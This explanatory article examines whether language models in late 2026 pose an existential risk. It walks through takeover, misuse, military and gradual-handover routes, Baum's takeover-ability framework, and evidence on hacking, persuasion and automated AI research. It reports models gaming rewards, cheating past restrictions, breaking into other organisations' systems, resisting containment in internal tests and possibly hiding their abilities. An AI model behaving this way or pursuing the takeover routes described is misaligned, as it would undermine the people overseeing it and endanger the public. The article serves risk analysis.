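# Do Current Language Models Pose an Existential Risk?

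## What does it mean for a language model to pose an existential risk?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether this kind of AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end human control over the future. Much of that argument is about systems nobody has built yet. When people discuss whether the models that exist in late 2026 could do either, they often talk past each other because they have different models and dangers in mind. Some are thinking of public chatbots and others of unreleased research models, and the danger they imagine may be AI turning against humans or AI giving a terrorist expert instruction.

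### From predicting text to taking actions

A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To make a language model, developers feed one an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model will continue any text plausibly, including false or nasty text. To make it useful, developers train it further, rewarding answers that people rate well and successful solutions to problems with checkable results.

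This trial-and-error method, called reinforcement learning, is behind much of the recent progress. A known fault of the method is that more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, for instance by cheating to get past a restriction when that scores higher (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). This is one form of misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not want.

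A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that works through many steps by itself. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list of commands it may use. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next one, until it finishes the job or someone stops it. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. Because the program carries out the commands the model writes, the objection that a model only produces words has little force against agents, though it was reasonable for the chatbots of 2022.

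### Existential and catastrophic

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could happen without anyone dying, for example if AI systems ran everything and people lived in comfort but could never take back control. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as thousands of deaths, that humanity would survive.

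In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave an example of a catastrophic risk: a swarm of misaligned agents that takes over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible, but people would recover from it. An engineered disease that left no survivors would be existential. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) mentions a disease that kills most of the world's population. Whether that would be existential depends on what the survivors manage to rebuild.

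The risk of mass death is easy to confuse with the risk of human extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues accept that AI could play a part in the deaths of millions, but call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely. These views are consistent, because evidence that a model could help kill many people is not enough to show that it could cause extinction. Nor does an argument against extinction show that the model is safe.

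A model can also raise existential risk indirectly, by making a nuclear war or a pandemic more likely or harder to handle. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe such pathways in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, none of which requires human-level AI. They mostly leave aside the benefits of AI, and they don't estimate how much each pathway adds to the risk or what the net effect is.

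### Three groups of present models

"Present models" are those in use in late 2026, and the public has access to only some of them.

Public models are open to ordinary users, while restricted models are available only to users the company has vetted. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is public, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is restricted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to authorised organisations.

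An earlier version, Fable 5, released in June, had such a safeguard. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered questions on certain topics in its place. This happened in under 5% of sessions, some of them involving harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach "Critical", the top level on the company's own scale of cyber ability. OpenAI also limited the released version to defensive uses and is opening the advanced functions to defenders in stages, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (2026).

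Other models are used only within the companies that built them. Mills reported in Axios, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests, but some of this power has been shown publicly. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

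Whether current models could cause an existential catastrophe may depend on which of three threats is meant. The first is that somebody will use a model to build a weapon. Anyone can try this with Fable, and only its safeguards prevent it. Mythos gives dangerous help more readily, but few people have access to it. The second threat is that the model itself will do something its makers did not want. Vetting customers and filtering biology questions do little to prevent that, so Fable and Mythos are probably about equally dangerous in this respect, and a stronger internal model may be worse than both. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The third threat is that society will slowly come to depend on AI for everything. Here the public models matter most, because they have the most users.

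### Four routes, and what each one needs

Veiga, reporting for the Associated Press, sorts doomsday scenarios into two kinds. In one, a self-improving superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost every mental task) gains control of humanity. In the other, a rogue state or a criminal uses AI as a weapon. This classification leaves out two routes that don't require any person or AI to intend harm.

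In a takeover, AI systems rather than people decide what happens to the world, and people cannot shut them down. For this to happen, a model would have to be misaligned and able to acquire computers and money, hide what it was doing, and withstand everyone trying to stop it. People would only have to fail to notice or fail to act in time.

In cases of misuse, a model can cause harm by doing exactly what its user asks. The risk depends partly on uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other resources that person has. A model that repeats information already available in a library gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. A catastrophe would also require a person who wants mass death, can get past the safeguards, and can do whatever the model cannot, which for a biological weapon includes the laboratory work.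 For the result to be existential, the weapon would have to kill everyone or leave survivors who could never recover, which is much harder than killing thousands.

A language model could also pose an existential risk if a military delegates decisions to it, either by letting it decide or by following its advice without real review. The model would only have to be plausible enough for officers to trust it, even if it had no hostile aim and little ability, because nuclear weapons already provide the destructive power. Richards and colleagues think such accidents are more likely with flawed, less intelligent AI than with superintelligent AI. They cite the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which runs on a list of preset conditions stored on tape. This route depends almost entirely on people, since a government has to give the model a role in these decisions and then fail to overrule it.

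In a gradual handover, people delegate tasks to models across ordinary life, including in hiring, lending, news, research and administration. This can happen simply because models become cheaper or better than people at one task after another. Each decision to delegate looks sensible, but together these decisions leave people relying on systems they can no longer understand or replace. No single step is a disaster, so there is no obvious moment to object. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) touched on this early when it asked whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones".

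An argument against one of these routes can fail to address the others. Richards and colleagues, for example, argue that AI depends on people to mine metals, build power plants and lay cables. Until all of that is automated, an AI that killed humanity would cut off its own supplies. This is a good argument against an intelligent machine choosing extinction today. It does not apply to a terrorist, who may not care what happens to the power plants, or to a false alarm in a nuclear command centre, where the danger does not depend on an AI's interests. Nor does it rule out a takeover in which an AI keeps people alive as workers but removes them from power.

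The same flaw in a model can reduce one risk and increase another. Models still hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact. A model that makes frequent mistakes will probably fail to carry out a long secret plan, so its errors somewhat reduce the risk of takeover. But those errors are dangerous if the model is advising a general who has ten minutes to make a decision.

### "Not yet" and "not ever"

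The claim that current language models could pose an existential risk needs different evidence from the claim that their successors soon could. Tests of existing models bear directly on what those models can do now. A claim about their successors also depends on how fast abilities are growing and whether the means of control are keeping up.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Veiga cites, drew on more than 100 independent experts. It found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not yet at levels that could enable a loss of control. It also described the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous".

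A "not yet" can go stale quickly. In July 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) held that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician, and that plenty of time therefore remained. In December 2025 *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) treated sixty years without recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, as grounds for doubting a near-term catastrophe. By the following summer, on Amodei's account, recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. (It does not follow that catastrophe is close. It follows that one reason for thinking it far off has gone.)

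Few sceptics make the much stronger claim that language models will never pose an existential risk. Richards and colleagues grant that extinction by a superintelligent rogue AI is "not an impossibility". Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, whom Brookings quotes, came closer to making the claim in 2023, when they argued that no amount of training on language alone would bring a system close to human intelligence. Even if they were right, their argument may not apply to current models, because developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks.

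### How the dispute began

People have worried about intelligent machines since at least 1951, when Alan Turing predicted that they would eventually take control. The current dispute took shape around two short texts from the spring of 2023. In the first, a letter dated 22 March, the non-profit Future of Life Institute called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The letter has more than 31,000 signatures, but the labs did not pause.

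In a one-sentence statement released on 30 May 2023, the signatories declared that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The release refers to "advanced, future AI systems", and neither text contains a claim that the models of 2023 could kill everyone.

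Critics objected that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. An editorial in *Nature*, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and disputes, urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards and colleagues argued that making extinction a global priority would displace other issues, such as surveillance or the effect of AI on workers, because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and public attention tends to concentrate on a few topics. Rules written for a superintelligence may also suit present problems badly. For example, limits on publishing AI models openly might keep a dangerous model out of circulation, but they might equally protect monopolies.

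They compare the other side's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If importance is harm multiplied by probability, an infinite harm outweighs any finite one as long as its probability is above zero. They point out that people do not live this way. Governments, for example, spend relatively little on preventing an asteroid strike, though one could end the species. They would let some research on extinction continue, but they don't think it should be the top priority.

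*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays out the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms as a causal chain, and finds the links weak. For instance, extinction talk is supposed to produce hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. The paper does accept that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms, though whether extinction talk made those executives prominent is a separate question.

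Some direct evidence also comes from Hoes and Gilardi, whose work is reviewed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). They found that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. This suggests that individuals can worry about both, but it doesn't settle what happens to budgets and legislative calendars, where Richards and colleagues had located the problem. *Big Bang, Low Bar* fairly asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, though that is easier for a reader than for a ministry with limited money and time.

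This objection is about priorities. Whether talk of extinction is a harmful distraction is a separate question from whether the danger is real. The comparison with Pascal's wager works only if the probability of extinction is tiny, which is the point in dispute.

For a while the objectors had more influence. Brookings wrote approvingly that policymakers had turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris AI summit. That November, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI*, Meredith Whittaker told an audience in Lisbon that AI was "already killing us today" through unemployment, surveillance and other harms. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) partly blamed the people who were worried about existential risk. He wrote that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, that they sounded like religion or science fiction, and that a backlash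 was bound to come.

The debate revived in September 2026. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had got past another organisation's security. Two former Anthropic safety researchers then complained publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention, and days later Amodei called for slower development. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Amodei still thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents and there was little to learn from studying them. Veiga concluded that "No one knows" how reasonable the fears are now. There is no consensus on how likely any of the scenarios is, and no widely accepted estimate of when one might happen.

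## What would a model need to take control, and how close are present models?

No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody has a tested theory of what one would require. Researchers can still list the abilities a takeover would probably need and compare models with that list. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) does this for GPT-4 and other models of that time. The list is still useful, though much of the paper's assessment of the models is out of date.

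Baum considers two kinds of takeover. In the rapid kind, a single system quickly becomes far more capable, perhaps by rewriting its own code or seizing computers, and then defeats anyone who tries to stop it. Baum's example is a model that turns the whole world into a factory for predicting text better and kills everyone as a side effect. In the gradual kind, people entrust more and more of the economy to many connected systems, until those systems can run without people. The list of abilities comes mostly from theories of the rapid kind.

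### Seven characteristics and a formula

The first six characteristics are abilities, which Baum adapted from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The seventh concerns what the system would use those abilities for.

- C1, intelligence amplification: the system can make itself more capable, for example by getting more computing power, copying itself or changing its own code.
- C2, strategizing: it can plan towards distant goals in a complicated world where intelligent opponents resist.
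- C3, social manipulation: it can get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not, through persuasion, trade, deception or threats.
- C4, hacking: it can find and exploit security flaws, whether to escape restrictions, take over computers or learn about people.
- C5, technology research: it can develop new technologies, such as weapons or surveillance, that give it an advantage over people.
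- C6, economic productivity: it can earn money and buy resources, or automate so much that the economy no longer needs people.
- C7, dangerous goals: it pursues aims that would lead to a takeover and a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe is only a by-product.

Baum combines them in what he calls a highly simplified model:

R = P_T(C1, C2, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a particular system. P_T is the probability that the system could take over, which depends on the six abilities. P_K is the probability that a system able to take over would do so with catastrophic results, which depends on its goals. Suppose a system had a 1% chance of being able to take over, and a 10% chance of doing so disastrously if it could. The risk would be 0.1%. (These numbers are only for illustration. Baum gives none.)

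Because the formula is a product, the risk is close to zero if a system lacks the abilities to take over or has harmless goals. The formula doesn't specify how the six abilities combine, which is the hard part because they can strengthen one another. For example, a system that is good at deceiving people can get their passwords more easily, and one that earns money can buy computing power. Baum also warns that the seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, and deliberately says little about each so that the list can't serve as a guide.

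### How the models of 2024 measured up

Baum found traces of all six abilities but rated P_T low, "perhaps very low". His main reason was that the models were bad at strategizing, which he considered arguably the most important ability for takeover. In one test he cites, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". The task requires thinking about the end of the sentence before starting it, which GPT-4 apparently couldn't do.

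Baum gave three reasons for not putting P_T at zero. The models might have undiscovered abilities. Researchers might be wrong about which abilities a takeover requires. And the models might be hiding what they could do, though he pointed out that one could suspect any AI system of this.

Baum found little reassurance in the possibility that models lack dangerous goals. A model that only recognises patterns in text, without understanding the world, might never come up with the idea of escaping to get more resources. But such a model probably couldn't take over anyway, and if it understood the world well enough to do so, its goals might be dangerous. The incidents in which models have acted against instructions are relevant to P_K. P_T depends on models' abilities, which have changed a great deal since 2024.

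### The six abilities in late 2026

| Ability | Models of 2024, according to Baum | Models of late 2026 | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, intelligence amplification | Small gains in narrow fields | Progress at one leading company has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI | Models choosing the direction of research |
| C2, strategizing | Failed at simple planning | Complete half of well-defined tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours | Long plans that succeed against people fighting back |
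| C3, social manipulation | Some deception, in games and anecdotes | Change people's opinions in large experiments | Getting wary people to take harmful actions over months |
| C4, hacking | A tool for human hackers | Get past real organisations' security | Keeping stolen computers once defenders respond |
| C5, technology research | A tool for human scientists | Prove famous open problems | Building and testing new physical technology alone |
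| C6, economic productivity | Help for workers, from unprofitable companies | Match professionals on 41.3% of a set of freelance projects | Earning money that no person controls |

The best stand-in for strategizing is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To estimate it, METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do many tasks, records how long they take, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a best horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models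 had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not to how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks, since a thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This requires at least some of what people mean by planning.

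The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ. If the same error applied to the 27 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

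A bigger problem is that METR's tasks have no adversary. They are mostly well-specified software jobs that a computer can grade. Baum's definition of strategizing includes intelligent opposition, so a time horizon measured without any is weak evidence of a model's ability to handle it. A takeover plan would also depend on judgement, because the model would have no automatic way to check whether each step had been a good idea.

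Models are weaker at tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

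Baum's evidence on social manipulation was thin. GPT-4 had reportedly told a worker that it was a person with poor eyesight to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep robots out). In a game where one player secretly kills the others, more advanced models were better at getting away with it. There are now proper experiments on persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training and instructing a model to persuade made it much more persuasive, but the methods that increased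 persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

So false statements, which Baum expected to limit models' power over people, may not limit it much. But these experiments measure how much people's answers to a political questionnaire change. Persuading a security engineer to hand over a password, after years of training not to, is a different task. So is keeping a hundred people loyal to a secret plan, which nobody could ethically test in an experiment.

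Baum's main point about hacking was that people were using models as tools, whereas a takeover would require a model to hack by itself and for its own purposes. This combines two conditions that his formula separates. Whether a model can carry out an attack without help belongs in P_T, and whether it would do so for its own purposes belongs in P_K. A model that can break into a network from start to finish for a customer has the ability, regardless of who chose the target.

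Present models seem to have much of that ability. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework reserved its "Critical" level of cyber ability for models that could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, and GPT-6 Astra has reached that level. The break-ins that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed over the summer are further evidence. But a takeover would need more than a break-in. The largest models run on groups of specialised chips in data centres, where the chips' owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them, and defenders can use models too.

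Technology research has changed even more. In 2022 Meta had to withdraw Galactica, a language model for scientists, after three days because it invented false science. In 2026 models have produced some of the most important proofs in decades, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) overturned two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model found the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. It is no longer plausible that language models can only rearrange what people already know.

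However, mathematics suits models unusually well. A computer can check a proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and learn from the ones that work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the acceleration it could measure was concentrated in programming and mathematics, partly for this reason. The technologies on Baum's list are weapons and surveillance systems. Developing them means building, testing and rebuilding them, which takes materials, workshops and time. A model might design a better drone, but it would still need people or robots to build and test it.

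In 2024, economic productivity seemed to Baum one of the two most promising abilities, despite his doubts about hallucinations and about companies that were losing money on every model. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic's launch page for Claude Fable 5.2 reported a score of 41.3% for that model.

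That is a remarkable rise, but the model still falls short on more than half of the projects, all of which consist only of remote work. Baum asked whether a system could improve its own position relative to people, and at present a model's earnings belong to its developer or user. An agent with access to a bank account could spend money in ways the owner didn't want, but it would depend on the owner not checking the account.

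### When models do the research

Intelligence amplification deserves the most attention, because Baum said in advance what would worry him. In 2024, people did the leading research on language models, using enormous amounts of computing power. Models had helped to improve models only in narrow ways, for example by writing a million programming puzzles and solutions to train on. Baum wrote that if existing models were doing most of the leading research, it would be "a much bigger concern for takeover risk".

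Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), citing the company's own risk report, says that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's main software. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) from ai.rud.is points out that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because models scored too close to the top of its best tests to be told apart.

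Anthropic then let METR staff spend eleven weeks inside the company, where they conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

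Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers go faster, which is a fair safety reason and also a commercial one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws attention to METR's finding that it observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

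Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates that training efficiency would have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace of AI progress to double. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.) A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that power. Researchers can speed up only the second. If the two had been contributing equally and computing power kept growing as before, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the pace of progress.

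Finding those improvements takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. With the same computing power, two to three times the progress then takes four to nine times the labour. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, Cotra arrives at about ten times, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic employees had informally reported a figure of about twelve. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumed formula.

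Whether Baum's condition has been met depends on what "most of the research" means. Cotra estimates that AI supplies about nine-tenths of the effective labour. But if, as METR's figures suggest, progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7 out of 1.9, or less than two-fifths of current progress. People also still decide what to work on. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that it isn't yet. Baum's warning sign has partly appeared, and it is much closer than he expected in 2024.

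Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how models perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models at the start of September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the possible replies that Anthropic is far ahead and that some of the tasks employees set are impossible. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of ordinary research work. Research may still have sped up, because people can get a lot done by giving models many short tasks and checking the results.

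In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed Anthropic's conclusion about automated research. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, while Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" it.

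These two findings are compatible because the threshold concerns the speed of research, not what a model could do to the world. A model that helps people build its successor twice as quickly may be no better at deceiving or overpowering them. But any danger the successor poses arrives sooner, and people have less time to study it first. Improving AI for a company is also different from a model improving itself. At Anthropic, people decide which models to train and own the computers that train them. A model would have to influence those decisions without anyone noticing for this to become the kind of amplification a rapid takeover requires.

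Baum put P_T so low mainly because models could not plan, but they can now plan tasks of about a day that have a clear goal. P_T must be higher than it was in 2024. It is probably still low for public models, because to take over, a model would have to combine its abilities for a long time, against opponents, and on tasks where nobody grades its answers. The evidence for these abilities is weakest under those conditions. Less can be said about unreleased models, because their developers, who know the most about them, have published little.

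### What a text generator can reach

Some people thought that none of these abilities would matter, because a language model has no way of acting on the world. The economist Noah Smith made this case in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), on his blog Noahpinion. He listed ways humanity could die fairly quickly, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and killer robots, and found no plausible way for a chatbot to cause any of them. He argued that robots don't act by reading text, and that chatbots run only when somebody types to them and can't get into a bank's computers "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do".

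Developers then built and trained them to do that sort of thing. An agent keeps running without a new question from the user, and it can use a bank's website through the same browser as a customer. Gangwar's report of large robotics gains for Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that robots are improving too. A reader commented under the post that hardly anyone in AI safety thought the chatbots of 2023 would destroy the world, and that people in the field worried about what the chatbots were leading to. Smith had partly anticipated this objection, and allowed that a more general AI might kill everyone.

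Smith's argument about persuasion holds up better. Smith points out that people already talk each other into terrible things through cults, despots and social media, and argues that if one persuasive voice is enough to set off a superweapon, the weapon's safeguards are the problem and some human will eventually set it off. Smith is right that the safeguards belong on the weapon. The argument is less convincing as a reason to disregard models, since a model can talk to millions of people at once, which a cult leader can't do.

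Smith also argued that a rogue model would have to destroy humanity as one of its first harmful acts. If it did something less harmful first, people would hear about it and be on their guard. Something like this happened when people heard about the break-ins of summer 2026. Company heads called for slower development, but in November Anthropic released a more capable model. Such warnings make a surprise takeover much harder if people act on them.

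### Power plants, chips and people

Even a model with all six abilities would depend on people to keep its machines running, a point Richards and colleagues made about mines, power plants and cables. Data centres need constant electricity and cooling, their chips wear out, and much of the world's chip manufacturing takes place in Taiwan, in some of the most complicated factories ever built. No present model could run all of this alone, nor could any collection of present robots.

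This means that a present model could not bring about Baum's story of the text-prediction factory. It also makes deliberate extermination a bad plan for any system that understands its own situation. It offers less protection against a system that doesn't. Models make mistakes, and one that started something lethal without thinking through the consequences would itself fail only after the people had died.

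The objection is much weaker against a takeover that leaves people alive. Dictators depend completely on other people to grow food and repair power lines, but they can still rule because each person has reasons to keep working and finds it hard to organise with the rest. Baum lists trade and coercion among the means of social manipulation, and an AI system could use them to get the same result. Engineers could keep the power on for wages, out of fear, or because they believed they were still working for the company. A system might also have willing human partners, such as a government that thought it was in charge.

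Because models depend on computers that people control, people can turn them off. At present this is a strong protection, since a company can stop running its own models and a government can cut the power to a data centre. It works only if someone notices the danger in time, knows which computers to turn off and is willing to do it. If stolen copies were running elsewhere, it would be harder to know which computers to turn off. People also become less willing to turn off data centres as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on them, because a shutdown would hurt people immediately to prevent a danger that might not be real.

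In Baum's gradual scenario, people lose control as the economy becomes so automated that they can't remove the machines without system failures and suffering. At that point, people depend on the AI systems at least as much as the systems depend on them. Later, the systems can maintain themselves and no longer need people. The physical objection is about how far away that last stage is. The earlier stages could come while people still run every power plant.

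## How often do present models fail, and does that make them safe?

A model with a time horizon of 27 hours fails at half of all tasks of that length. This failure rate makes a secret plan to overpower humanity less likely to succeed, but how much less depends on how models fail and whether they can repair a mistake or try again.

### Guessing

Some of the worst-looking error figures of autumn 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test run by the firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model loses points only for wrong answers, not for declining to answer.

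GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none, so Astra's 59% does not mean that most of its answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, got 79% of the questions right and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, the best of any model. It must therefore have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination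 rate about 57% (12 out of 21).

A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. The tiny model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest, at 8%, because it rarely gave a wrong answer to questions it couldn't answer correctly. The rate also varies with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the test can't show how often a model misleads an ordinary user. It does show that some of the strongest models still guess a lot when they should say they don't know, and that others do so much less.

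### The same task, five times

Agents take actions as well as answer questions, and an average score leaves out much of what their users need to know. For example, if an agent completes 80% of its tasks, its user can learn which tasks not to give it if it always fails at the same 20%, but not if it fails at random.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tried to measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were.

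The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the agent's five attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04.

Over two years of new models, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks. Agents that could do a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of doing a task. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models got better at stating how confident they should be, and they broke the rules less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

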